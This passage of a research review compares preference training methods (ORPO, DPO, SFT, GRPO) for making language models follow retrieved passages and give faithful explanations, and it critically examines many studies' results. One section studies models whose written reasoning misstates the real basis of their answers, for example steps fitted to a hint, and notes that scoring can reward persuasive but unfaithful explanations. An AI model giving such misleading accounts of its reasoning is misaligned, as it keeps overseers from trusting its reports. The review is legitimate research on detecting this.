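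The paper's general claim is that ORPO surpasses SFT because rejected responses teach finer distinctions. The main results cited for this claim come from the GPT-4o mini data, where ORPO's exact match fell on four of the five measures in the table. Across all generators, ORPO was ahead in 14 of 20 comparisons, or 10 of 16 without MuSiQue. A narrower claim fits the table better, namely that rejected responses reliably helped on the dataset that supplied the training questions but helped elsewhere only with some generators.

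The GPT-4o mini losses may have occurred partly because ORPO was training against good responses. A better generator is more likely to find the right answer without being told it, so more of its "unverified" responses, which ORPO treats as rejected, would be good. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama is also a strong generator, and its data led to only a small loss on one test. Counting how many unverified responses were wrong would help settle the question.

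ORPO did better on LongBench, where it led with three of the four generators on both the single-document and multi-document parts. These gains are small, and the multi-document part includes MuSiQue itself. The gains also depend on the measure. On the multi-document part, F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, rose by 1.8 to 6.9 points for all four generators, including GPT-4o mini, for which exact match fell. On the single-document part, the Qwen data raised exact match by 1.3 points but lowered F1 by 3.1.

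ORPO's two results on 2WikiMultiHopQA are hard to reconcile. With GPT-4o mini data, its F1 was 5.8 points below SFT's on the ordinary test but 9.8 points above on the LongBench version. ORPO may help more with long inputs, though its gains on the other two multi-document sets were much smaller (0.1 and 2.5 points). The LongBench version has only 200 questions, so chance could explain some of the reversal.

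### What answer scores measure

Exact match depends heavily on how a model finishes its response. Yang and colleagues also report a more lenient score, substring match, which counts a response as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. On MuSiQue, the untrained model scored 19.0 on exact match but 64.2 on substring match. With GPT-4o mini data, SFT scored 62.8 on substring match and ORPO 66.4. SFT did not improve on the untrained model's substring match, so most of its apparent benefit came from teaching the model to end with one short answer.

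Substring match also changes the comparison between ORPO and SFT. With GPT-4o mini data, ORPO's large losses on 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA almost disappear. ORPO scores 85.0 to SFT's 85.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and 81.2 to SFT's 80.8 on HotpotQA. The two models' responses contained the correct answer about equally often, but the ORPO model was less likely to end with it in the expected form. ORPO's gain on MuSiQue shrinks to 3.6 points.

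Substring match, the more lenient score, can mark a wrong answer as correct. One question asks for the first elected president of a country where many expelled French Jews settled. A model trained on SeaLong, an earlier dataset, considered the correct answer, Gabriel Narutowicz of Poland, but concluded with János Áder of Hungary. Substring match marks this as correct because the response contains Narutowicz's name. Neither score is clearly better, since the stricter one penalises a correct answer in the wrong form and substring match rewards a model for listing candidates.

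A more basic problem is that a correct answer is not evidence of context faithfulness. Two of the three kinds of rejected response normally end with the correct answer, because the generator had it in the prompt. The Loughborough response would score full marks on exact match, even though the training is meant to discourage that kind of reasoning. The questions are also about facts in Wikipedia, so a model can answer some from memory. Testing the trained models without documents would show how many.

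The LongFaith model's answer to the question about presidents shows that a model can reach the correct answer without citing support for the step that decides it. Yang and colleagues present the answer as a success, and it does end with Narutowicz. The model first cites a document as saying that many of the expelled Jews settled in what is now Germany. It then names Poland as their destination, without a citation, and looks up Poland's first president.

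The study's closest measure of faithfulness is a citation score, an F1 that compares the documents a response cites with those that MuSiQue's creators and others marked as relevant. Among models trained on 1,000 to 8,000 examples, those with better citation scores also had better exact match. This evidence is encouraging but limited. More training data could improve both scores without one causing the other. A model can also cite the right document for a claim the document doesn't support, or attach a citation to something it remembered, as in the Berlin example. Checking each sentence against its source, as in SCOPE's evaluation, would test faithfulness more directly.

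All of these results come from fine-tuning a single model, which Yang and colleagues list as a limitation. Changing the generator four times shows how the results vary with the data, but not how they would differ if another model were fine-tuned on the same pairs.

### When the passage contradicts memory

Answer accuracy is a much better proxy for context faithfulness on the altered passages that Bi and colleagues wrote for Context-DPO than on unaltered ones, because a model cannot have remembered the altered facts. For example, a model that names Željko Komšić as head of state of the United States must have taken that answer from the passage.

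Their test, ConFiQA, has three parts with 6,000 questions each. In the first, each question needs one fact, which the passage changes. In the other two, each question needs a chain of two to four facts, and the passage changes one of them in the second part and all of them in the third. To make a passage, the researchers had GPT-4 describe each person or thing in about 100 words that included the true fact. They then replaced the relevant name throughout, along with its aliases and related word forms.

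More capable models sometimes followed these passages less often. Before any extra training, Llama-2-7B gave the passage's answer to 61.5 per cent of the single-fact questions, Llama-3-8B to 35.8 per cent and GPT-4o to 12.1 per cent. Bi and colleagues think that better-trained models have higher confidence in facts learned during training, though they say this needs more testing.

DPO raised Llama-3-8B's scores on the three parts from 35.8 to 69.7 per cent, 30.6 to 54.6 per cent and 21.7 to 48.9 per cent. Qwen2-7B improved more, from 24.0 to 74.3 per cent, 21.7 to 61.2 per cent and 10.0 to 54.9 per cent. The training carried over to altered passages from Natural Questions, a dataset based on real search queries, where four models' scores rose from 50.8–60.7 per cent to 88.9–98.4 per cent.

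SFT on the same faithful responses hardly changed the results. Bi and colleagues conclude that SFT does not teach a model the general aim of following the context, whereas comparing pairs of responses does. Yet for Qwen2-7B, changing the prompt did more than their SFT. When they attributed the passage to someone called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion", the model's single-fact score rose from 24.0 to 58.0 per cent, though Llama-3-8B's fell slightly. They give a batch size for DPO but no learning rate or number of passes through the data for either method, so it is hard to tell whether the SFT models were trained properly.

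### Repeating the SFT comparison

Other researchers have since used SFT and Context-DPO as baselines. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, tested both on ConFiQA and on a new benchmark, CoFaithfulQA, in which the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong. To build it, they asked a model each question repeatedly without documents and kept the questions to which it usually gave the same answer. Two other language models then identified the answers that contradicted the passage. These conflicts are closer to ordinary use than conflicts created with invented facts, such as a false head of state.

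Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a less controlled comparison in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*. They trained their SFT baseline on 10,000 synthetic questions, half with altered facts, so it differs from Context-DPO in both data and loss. They also tested on FaithEval, a set of multiple-choice science questions whose passages contradict common knowledge.

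All the results in the table are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and give the percentage of answers that agree with the passage. The groups of researchers used different prompts and scoring rules, so results are comparable within a row but not between groups.

| Researchers | Test | Untrained | SFT | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | ConFiQA, one fact | 35.8 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Bi and colleagues | ConFiQA, all facts in a chain altered | 21.7 | 23.5 | 48.9 |
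| Huang and colleagues | ConFiQA, one fact | 26.2 | 78.0 | 81.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | ConFiQA, all facts in a chain altered | 4.5 | 62.0 | 58.2 |
| Huang and colleagues | CoFaithfulQA, average of six datasets | 63.4 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Si and colleagues | ConFiQA, all three parts | 58.2 | 70.3 | 72.9 |
| Si and colleagues | FaithEval | 52.0 | 43.0 | 37.5 |

In later experiments by Huang and colleagues, SFT raised the single-fact score by more than 50 points, to within 4 points of Context-DPO, and did better than Context-DPO on both multi-hop parts of ConFiQA. SFT was also ahead on four of the six datasets in CoFaithfulQA. The 33-point gap that Bi and colleagues reported on single-fact questions was therefore probably due more to their SFT run than to the value of rejected responses.

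Both methods score worse on FaithEval than the untrained model, and Context-DPO scores worst. Si and colleagues found the same order with Qwen2.5-7B. Training a model to follow altered passages about people and countries evidently did not teach it to follow altered passages about science, at least in a multiple-choice format.

Rejected responses may also have helped preserve accuracy in another test, which uses passages retrieved for ordinary questions, some of them irrelevant or missing the answer. SFT cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 44.8 to 21.0 per cent, while Context-DPO left it at 43.8. The penalty for moving away from the reference model might explain this difference equally well. With Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods were only 2 points apart.

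A DPO baseline can also fail to improve a model. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports rerunning Context-DPO training on three models, using part of ConFiQA. On held-out single-fact questions, exact match rose from 49.0 to 76.7 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 44.0 to 52.7 for Mistral-7B, but fell from 64.2 to 63.9 for Qwen3-8B. None of the Qwen model's ten scores across five tests changed by more than 0.3 points. This suggests that training barely changed the weights, so the result is weak evidence that the method fails on newer models.

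### Trusting a wrong passage

Bi and colleagues train only on pairs in which the passage is false and the chosen response follows it. Following the passage is faithful to the context, but risky in a system that retrieves web pages, which may be outdated or fabricated. The pairs contain no example in which the model should express doubt.

Bi and colleagues count a response as faithful only if it gives the passage's answer without negating it or mentioning the original answer, so a model gets no credit for expressing doubt about the passage. For example, it would get none for writing "the passage names Komšić, but Moore was British and the head of state is Charles III", although many readers would find that response the most useful.

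They checked whether training had damaged what the models knew. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by about 2 points at most. But this test supplies no passage, so it shows that the models could still recall facts when nothing contradicted them, but not whether they would notice that a passage was false.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, studied how a model's errors change when a method pushes it to follow the passage. They distinguish over-confidence errors, in which the model answers from memory instead of the passage, from incorrect-match errors, in which it uses the passage but takes the wrong answer from it. They tested a prompting method and a decoding method, which changes how the model picks each token, on versions of MuSiQue and SQuAD whose passages contradict models' memory. The table gives each kind of error as a percentage.

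| Method | Over-confidence, MuSiQue | Over-confidence, SQuAD | Incorrect match, MuSiQue | Incorrect match, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 13.6 | 16.4 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Prompting method | 9.0 | 9.0 | 6.4 | 14.1 |
| Decoding method | 7.3 | 9.0 | 14.3 | 16.4 |

On average, over-confidence errors fell by 6.4 points and incorrect matches rose by 6.7 (the paper's summary swaps these two figures). The decoding method raised the total of the two on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues argue that these methods suppress the model's memory without helping it identify where memory and passage differ, so it accepts whatever the passage seems to offer.

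Neither method involves preference training, so the experiment doesn't test Context-DPO. But Context-DPO may have the same problem, because pairs made by swapping names don't train the model to reject a wrong name that appears in the passage. Adding rejected responses that pick such a name would target incorrect matches directly.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the model's memory instead of suppressing it. The model first lists claims about the question from memory. A search finds the parts of the passage closest in meaning to those claims, and the model drafts an answer from those parts. If it rates the draft as unreliable, it goes back to the full passage before answering. Without any training, this method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 67.8 to 79.9 per cent on MuSiQue and from 69.5 to 86.3 per cent on SQuAD.

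In these tests, the correct answer is still the one in the passage, so the gains show better reading, not better judgement about which passages to trust. A developer could train that judgement with preference pairs in which the chosen response reports what the passage says and points out the conflict, while the rejected response repeats the false claim without comment. The set would also need passages that are right where the model's memory is wrong, like those in CoFaithfulQA. Otherwise the model could lower its loss by questioning every passage that contradicted its memory.

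## Explanations and reasoning that match the model's answer

A program can check whether an answer agrees with a passage, but it is harder to check whether an explanation gives the model's actual reasons, because there is no record of those reasons to compare it with. Researchers building preference pairs for faithful reasoning therefore decide which explanations to reject using something they can measure, usually a form of agreement between the answer and the explanation. What the model learns depends on how closely that measure matches faithfulness.

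### Comparing the words behind an answer and its explanation

Admoni and colleagues compare the input words that influenced an answer with those that influenced its explanation. They adapted the idea from Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, whose version takes more than four minutes per example, too long for building a training set. Their faster procedure has five steps:

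1. The model answers a multiple-choice question. A feature-attribution method called LIME then blanks out random subsets of the input 500 times, records how the log-probability of the answer changes, and fits a linear model that gives each word a weight.
2. The researchers show the model its own answer, ask why it made that choice, and sample five explanations.
3. LIME weighs the same input words again for each explanation, this time by their effect on the explanation's log-probability.
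4. A program ranks the words by weight and computes the correlation between the answer's ranking and each explanation's ranking.
5. The explanation with the highest correlation becomes the chosen response, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response.

The correlation in the fourth step is Spearman's, which ignores the size of the weights and uses only their order:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

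Here m is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. Suppose the answer "windy" depends most on "sails", then on "windy", "calm" and "seas". An explanation that swaps the first two words in this ranking has a Σd² of 2 and a correlation of 0.8. One that depends most on "calm", then on "seas", "windy" and "sails", has a Σd² of 18 and a correlation of −0.8.

Real explanations differ much less. In the actual sails example, the better explanation scored 0.25 and the worse one 0.08. Admoni and colleagues multiply these scores by 100, and on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the worst of five explanations from Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 5 and the best about 32. Cosine similarity, which also takes the size of the weights into account, hardly separated them, averaging 7.7 for the worst and 8.7 for the best, so they built the pairs from rank correlation. Some of the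 wider spread in rank correlation may be noise, though, since LIME's weights come from random perturbations.

### SFT on the best explanations

On ECQA, Admoni and colleagues also trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on the pairs and another with SFT on the same chosen explanations, a control that most studies of reasoning faithfulness lack. The table shows the results when the trained model both answers and explains.

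| | Untrained | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, worst of five | 5.00 | −3.46 | 7.86 |
| Rank correlation, mean | 18.22 | 10.68 | 20.58 |
| Rank correlation, best of five | 31.30 | 24.47 | 33.45 |
| Cosine similarity, mean | 8.05 | 8.19 | 9.72 |
| Answer accuracy (per cent) | 70.34 | 71.53 | 69.70 |

SFT lowered the mean correlation by 41.4 per cent and DPO raised it by 13.0 per cent. The DPO gain is only 2.36 points on a scale where full agreement is 100, but it is unlikely to be due to chance because the standard errors are about a quarter of a point. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the contrast with rejected explanations is essential.

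SFT trained the model on the best of its own sampled explanations, which should have raised the average a little. The lack of rejected explanations for contrast could explain why SFT didn't help, but it doesn't obviously explain why the model ended up well below the untrained one.

The training settings are another possible cause. Both runs made ten passes through the data, but DPO's β was 5.13, about fifty times the common value of 0.1. With that β, the weight on a pair's gradient drops to a fifth of its initial size once the chosen explanation's probability relative to the rejected one has risen to 1.5 times its starting value. SFT has no such weighting, and its learning rate was also higher, so the SFT model may have moved too far from where it started. Stopping SFT after one pass, or adding a penalty for moving away from the reference model, would help separate the effect of the rejected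 explanations from the effect of limiting how far the model moves.

The gain also depends on which model's answers are being explained. When the untrained model answered and the DPO model only explained, the mean correlation was 20.22, so most of the gain remained. Most of it disappeared with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, where the mean rose from 22.52 to 24.71 when the trained model both answered and explained, but only to 22.65 when it explained the untrained model's answers. In the smaller model, training apparently changed what the answers depended on more than it improved the explanations of existing decisions, so it would be of little use for understanding a model already in service.

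### New questions and a second attribution method

The correlation also rose on two datasets that the models had not trained on: CODAH, which tests choosing the most sensible way to complete a sentence, and ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions. After the models trained on either ECQA or the easier science questions of ARC-Easy, the correlation rose by 10.9 to 13.9 per cent (1.5 to 2.3 points) for Llama-3.1-8B and by 9.5 to 14.3 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model.

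These figures again come from trained models explaining their own answers. When the trained 8-billion-parameter model instead explained the untrained model's answers on CODAH, the correlation fell by 3.4 or 6.0 per cent, depending on the training set. Accuracy sometimes fell too. After training on ECQA, the larger model's accuracy on CODAH dropped from 81.3 to 77.7 per cent, a larger drop than on any of the datasets used for training.

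The gains did not carry over to another attribution method. Admoni and colleagues built a second set of pairs with Layer Integrated Gradients (LIG), which adds up the model's sensitivity to each word as the input changes gradually from a blank baseline to the real text. Training on those pairs improved the LIG scores, but when the researchers scored the same models with LIME, none of the eight mean correlations changed by even half a point, roughly one standard error.

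Admoni and colleagues suggest that the two methods capture different notions of a word's importance. On 10,880 ECQA examples, LIME and LIG picked the same best explanation about 20 per cent of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60 per cent. Two random rankings of five explanations would produce the same numbers, although Admoni and colleagues call the agreement moderate. An explanation that LIME marks as chosen is therefore no more likely than any other to be the one that LIG would choose, so at most one of the two sets of labels can be tracking faithfulness closely.

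Admoni and colleagues deny that the models merely learned to exploit the quirks of one method, since cosine similarity also rose, by up to 92.8 per cent, although nobody trained for it. This is weak evidence, because the cosine scores come from the same LIME weights as the rank correlations, and a quirk in those weights would affect both. The 92.8 per cent rise was also only from 1.1 to 2.1 out of 100.

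A replication with Qwen2.5-7B on ECQA showed almost no improvement. The correlation of the worst explanation rose from 10.83 to 10.87 and that of the best from 36.98 to 37.02, while the median fell from 24.16 to 23.24, a drop more than twenty times either gain. It is fairer to say that the method did not work on this model, at least with the settings carried over from Llama, although the paper presents the result as the same pattern on a smaller scale.

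### Explanations that support the answer

Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, gave models hotel and product reviews and asked whether each was truthful or deceptive. In their opening example, GPT-4 cites a review's very positive language to justify calling it truthful, and gives the same reason when it has to defend calling it deceptive. Because this reason supports both verdicts, it cannot explain why the model chose one over the other.

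Their measure, called PEX, asks how far an explanation e shifts the model's own odds towards its answer a:

PEX = log[M(a | q, e) / M(not a | q, e)] − log[M(a | q) / M(not a | q)]

M is the model's probability and q is the question, including the review. If the model gives "truthful" a probability of 0.8 from the review alone and 0.9 with the explanation added, the score is log 9 − log 4, or 0.81. If the probability instead drops to 0.6, the score is −0.98, and the explanation is evidence against the answer it was meant to support. Statisticians call this score the weight of evidence. Following earlier work on it, Zhao and Daumé treat scores above 2 as consistent and scores below zero as inconsistent.

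By this standard, 61.7 per cent of explanations from Yi-1.5, 75.4 per cent from Llama-2 and 85.6 per cent from Mistral were inconsistent. Those numbers may overstate the problem, because the researchers had first fine-tuned the models to classify reviews, and such classifiers often give their answers very high probabilities. If adding the explanation lowers the probability of a model's answer from 0.99 to 0.98, the score is −0.70, although the explanation hardly contradicts the answer.

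To make preference pairs, Zhao and Daumé sampled 80 explanations for each review, half at a higher temperature, which makes samples more varied. They drew chosen responses from the top 10 per cent of scores and rejected ones from the bottom 10 per cent, or 5 per cent for the product reviews. DPO raised average scores by 1.8 to 6.6 points across the three models and two kinds of review. The paper also reports gains of up to 292.3 per cent, but percentages mean little for a score that can be zero or negative. Mistral's explanations of hotel reviews still averaged below zero after training. Its highest-scoring samples had averaged only −2.1, so it had few good examples to learn from.

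The comparison with the SFT baseline in this study measures the effect of adding preference training as a whole, not the contribution of the rejected explanations. The baseline was trained only on the correct labels for the reviews, not on the chosen explanations, and DPO started from that model. Training on labels may also have made the baseline's explanations worse. In Villa-Arenas, Nizamoglu and colleagues (2024), *Anchored Alignment for Self-Explanations Enhancement*, SFT on classification labels often lowered the quality of a Llama model's explanations, as rated by a stronger model, and DPO on pairs of explanations offset the loss. The ratings covered qualities such as clarity and coherence, not faithfulness, but some of the PEX gain could likewise come from DPO offsetting harm done by SFT.

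Zhao and Daumé separately tested whether explanations with higher PEX scores were more faithful. They reasoned that a faithful account of how a model decides should help an observer predict its decisions. They trained a student model on 10 or 20 reviews, each with the classifier's verdict and an explanation, then had it predict the classifier's verdicts on new reviews without explanations. The table gives the student's F1 score, averaged over the two training sizes.

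| Reviews and model | Verdicts only | With SFT model's explanations | With DPO model's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Mistral | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| Hotels, Llama-2 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Hotels, Yi-1.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Products, Mistral | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Products, Llama-2 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Products, Yi-1.5 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

The DPO explanations scored highest in every row, beating the SFT ones by 1.5 to 9.7 points. The largest gain is the least certain. It came with ten training reviews, where the two scores were 68.0 and 81.9, with confidence intervals of about ±12 and ±8 points. With twenty reviews, the gap shrank to 5.5 points.

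This is better evidence than a rise in the score used for training, because the student is never given a PEX score. However, the classifiers were right most of the time, with F1 scores of 93 or 94 on validation data, so an explanation that describes fake reviews well could help a student predict a classifier's labels even if the classifier had relied on something else. Reviews that the classifier gets wrong would make a better test, since only an explanation of how it actually decides should help a student predict its mistakes.

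### Editing the reasoning before the answer

Some researchers edit a model's reasoning and check how its answer changes. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which the intermediate reasoning fully determines the answer, so each edit has exactly one correct result. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking eight checklist items true or false and then counting the true ones. It marks seven as true and gives a grade of 7. When the researchers change one of the seven to false and ask for the grade again, the model correctly gives 6.

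In another task, the model has to give the output of a short program that adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the output is 8. The model writes out the steps, including the line "y = 4". If the researchers change that line to "y = 7", a model that relies on its written steps should answer 14, while one that computes the answer from the program itself will still answer 8.

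Across twelve models, answers often matched the original reasoning but did not follow the edits. On three of the four tasks, the share of cases where the model did both was on average 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the share where its answer matched the original reasoning. Larger models were not reliably better. The largest, with 235 billion parameters, matched its own written steps in 74 per cent of the programming cases, but also followed the edit in only 16 per cent.

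To train against this, Somov and colleagues built pairs from edited cases. The chosen response gives the answer that the edited reasoning implies, and the rejected response keeps the original answer. The table shows, in per cent, how DPO affected two models with 8 billion parameters. The figures for the trained models are averages of three runs with different random seeds, and the standard deviation applies to the "before and after" column. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of initially consistent answers that stayed consistent after the edit.

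| Task and model | Consistent before the edit | Consistent before and after | Standard deviation | Share that stayed consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading, Qwen-3 | 63 → 86 | 52 → 73 | under 1 | 83 → 85 |
| Chemistry grading, Llama-3.1 | 35 → 31 | 27 → 29 | under 1 | 77 → 94 |
| Fact-checking, Qwen-3 | 72 → 93 | 31 → 29 | under 1 | 43 → 31 |
| Fact-checking, Llama-3.1 | 51 → 50 | 26 → 29 | under 1 | 51 → 58 |
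| Claims about tables, Qwen-3 | 28 → 33 | 19 → 26 | 1 | 68 → 79 |
| Claims about tables, Llama-3.1 | 20 → 22 | 17 → 18 | 1 | 85 → 82 |
| Program output, Qwen-3 | 55 → 60 | 30 → 37 | 1 | 55 → 62 |
| Program output, Llama-3.1 | 32 → 41 | 22 → 34 | 14 | 69 → 83 |

Seven of the eight combined scores rose, but the two largest gains are less impressive than they look. Llama's 12-point gain on program output is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds, a variation that Somov and colleagues attribute mainly to answers in the wrong format. Qwen's 21-point gain on chemistry grading is stable, but it came mostly from counting the items marked true more accurately. The share of consistent grades that stayed consistent barely changed.

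Counting errors are a general problem for this test. When the researchers let a model pass its checklist to a simple software tool that computed the answer, the gap between the two scores nearly disappeared in most cases. Some of the apparent failures to use the reasoning were therefore failures to work out what it implied. The programming task seems to be an exception, since the larger Qwen models improved most with the tool and were also the best at working out the answer directly from the code.

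On fact-checking, DPO raised Qwen's accuracy from 63 to 92 per cent. It also raised consistency before the edit, meaning how often the verdict matched the checklist, from 72 to 93 per cent. But Qwen followed edits no more often than it did before training. Measuring only the match between verdict and checklist would have suggested that its reasoning had become much more faithful.

Somov and colleagues did not train a model with SFT on the chosen answers. The rejected answers may add little in the grading task, because the two responses differ by a single number in the same position. SFT on "6" would probably raise its probability mostly by lowering that of the model's old answer, "7".

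An earlier study, *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024), gives some support to that suspicion. Its system, FRODO, combines two small models. One learns through DPO to write correct chains of reasoning and to reject misleading or irrelevant ones. The other reads a chain and answers, and its training includes misleading chains paired with the wrong answers they lead to. For example, one question is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. A model that follows its reasoning should lean towards "yes" if the chain is about Poseidon and Neptune, both gods of the sea.

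They measured how far accuracy fell when a misleading chain replaced the correct one. A larger fall means the model relied more on the chain. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, the fall was 32.2 points after SFT on correct chains and 39.9 with FRODO. On QuaRel, which covers everyday physical relationships, it was 29.2 and 31.2. Without the training on misleading chains, FRODO's falls were 34.6 and 28.7 points, so that training accounted for most of the improvement. That training is ordinary SFT on altered reasoning, with no rejected response. The improvement seems to have come mainly from showing the model the same question with different reasoning and a different answer.

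### Steps that make no difference

An edit to a free-form chain of thought has no single correct consequence, so Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues (2025) use a looser test in *FRIT*. They replace one step with an unrelated fact, rewritten in the style of the original, and let the model continue. If the final answer changes, they count the step as causally important. If it doesn't, they delete the chain from that step on and have the model write new continuations until one reaches the original answer. They repeat this procedure until every step passes, and the resulting chain is the chosen response. The rejected response is the original chain with one random step replaced by an unrelated fact.

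Both chains in a pair have the same final answer, so the model can't tell them apart by which answer is correct. But the rejected chain contains a sentence unrelated to the question, and the model can lower its loss by avoiding such sentences, which it would rarely write anyway. The natural rejected response would be the unedited original chain, because its steps sound relevant but have no effect on the answer, and this is the problem the method is meant to correct.

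DPO on these pairs produced small gains in Mistral-7B, where the share of steps that mattered rose from 63.2 to 66.6 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 1.5 and 0.8 points on two other datasets. Qwen3-8B showed no sign of an effect on GSM8K, moving from 32.9 to 33.6 per cent with standard errors of 2.6 and 5.0 points. Swaroop and colleagues did not compare DPO with SFT on the chosen chains. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K also rose, from 35.0 to 42.6 per cent. They interpret this as a by-product of more faithful reasoning, but the model might also have become more accurate by learning to keep irrelevant facts out of its working.

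The scores of the two untrained models show a weakness in the test. When prompted to reason step by step, Qwen solved 91.4 per cent of the GSM8K problems and Mistral solved 35.0 per cent. A strong model can often recover from a nonsensical step and reach the same answer, whereas a weak one may reach a different answer. The test then counts the strong model's steps as unimportant and the weak model's as important, although the strong model may be reasoning more carefully. Paul and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave GPT-4 altered steps in mathematics problems. GPT-4 treated the altered steps as mistakes and still reached the correct answer, which lowered its score.

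Swaroop and colleagues also note that a pair's label can become wrong as training proceeds, because whether a step influences an answer depends on the model's current weights. They call this faithfulness drift. Pairs for context faithfulness don't have this problem, since "amoxicillin" remains unsupported by the hospital record however much the model changes. To limit drift, the team trained in three rounds of 480 questions and built new pairs before each round, but they did not measure how much this helped. Reinforcement learning deals with the problem more directly, because it can score new explanations as the model changes.

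### Consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests of this general kind measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another, usually before and after a change to the input. A faithful model should pass these tests, but so could a model that produces its answer and its explanation through separate computations, if the outputs fit together. They apply the same argument to their own measure, the one that Admoni and colleagues adapted. When they ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and 5 tasks, the results differed widely, which suggests that the tests do not all measure the same property. Sun and colleagues study the related question of whether training for one measure improves another.

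The objection applies most strongly to the attribution scores, which depend only on which input words made an explanation's text more or less probable, and not on what the explanation says. Suppose a model explained its choice of "windy" by writing that it had picked an option at random. That explanation would score well, whether or not it was true, if "sails" and "windy" were the words that most affected its probability. Barez and colleagues' definition also requires an explanation to describe correctly how the important factors combined, which two rankings of words don't show.

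PEX does depend on the content, but it rewards persuasion. In the trigonometry case from the first section, the steps written to fit the hint would probably raise the model's confidence in 4 and earn a good score, while hiding where the answer came from. An honest "I guessed" would barely change the odds and would score near zero. When other samples offered a convincing argument, the admission would be more likely to become a rejected response than a chosen one. Training on PEX could then make a model less likely to admit that it had no good reason for its answer. Zhao and Daumé claim only that consistency is a necessary step towards faithfulness, which is why their student test matters more than the rise in PEX.

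Tests that edit the reasoning come closer to what Barez and colleagues ask for, because they change a possible cause of the answer and observe the effect. The test by Somov and colleagues is the most convincing of these, since the answer has to change to one particular value. When the edit inserts an unrelated fact, as in FRIT, any change in the answer counts, including one caused by confusion. Still, following an edited checklist only shows that a model can take its answer from altered text. In an unedited case, the checklist and the student's essay usually point to the same grade, so the model could be basing its answer on either. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not evaluate the model's real internal reasoning.

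If a teacher only wants to correct a checklist and have the grade change to match, the model just needs to follow the edit, and preference training has had some success in teaching this. Finding out why the model gave the original grade requires evidence about the computation itself. None of these studies traced that computation before and after training, as Lindsey and other researchers did for the trigonometry problem.

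## Fixed pairs compared with reinforcement learning

DPO and ORPO usually train on pairs that researchers build before training starts. As the model changes, it may stop making the mistakes in those pairs and start making others. For reasoning faithfulness, the labels can also become wrong. Online training avoids both problems by sampling new responses from the current model. A common method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning.

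### How GRPO finds its own negatives

In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program or another model scores each one. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, give the formula for an answer's advantage, which compares its score r with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the group:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. An answer becomes a negative example by scoring below its group's average, so nobody labels rejected responses in advance.

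Suppose the model describes the hospital patient eight times. Seven sentences use "antibiotics" and score 1, and one uses "amoxicillin" and scores 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each faithful sentence has an advantage of 0.38 and the unfaithful one has an advantage of −2.65. Every token in a sentence gets that sentence's advantage. The eight advantages add up to zero, so if the sentences are equally long, their effects on the shared wording cancel in the first update, much as they do in DPO.

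Fresh samples help when one error replaces another. In an earlier example, training against "amoxicillin" made it rare but raised the probability of "azithromycin" to 0.25. A fixed pair would not correct the new error. In GRPO, about nine in ten groups of eight samples would contain it, and if the scorer recognised it as unsupported, training would make it less likely.

Rare errors are harder to catch with reinforcement learning. If one sentence in ten is unfaithful, 43 per cent of groups of eight sampled sentences contain no unfaithful sentence. The model learns nothing from such a group because all the scores are equal, whereas a fixed pair always includes an example of the error.

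GRPO also limits how far one batch can lower an answer's probability. Once a token's probability has fallen by a set fraction, a below-average score stops lowering it. Because the negatives come from the model's own output, they are rarely the very improbable responses that worsen the squeezing effect. Both features should reduce the side effects of negative examples, though the studies below do not measure this.

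The main drawback of GRPO is that it needs an automatic scorer throughout training, whereas people can check fixed pairs in advance. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the general view that preference methods using previously collected data scale better but perform worse. Fresh data is not always better, though, as Singh and colleagues' students did best on a mixture of old and new mistakes.

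### DPO and GRPO on school mathematics

*Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou, 2025) compares the two methods on GSM8K, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. An entailment model scored whether each model's reasoning implied the reference explanation, and a larger language model, Gemma 3 27B, scored the reasoning's coherence and correctness. All scores run from 0 to 1.

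| Model size | Method | Accuracy | Entailment | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | DPO | 0.315 | 0.313 | 0.134 |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 0.250 | 0.476 | 0.120 |
| 14 billion | DPO | 0.740 | 0.314 | 0.576 |
| 14 billion | GRPO | 0.755 | 0.491 | 0.748 |

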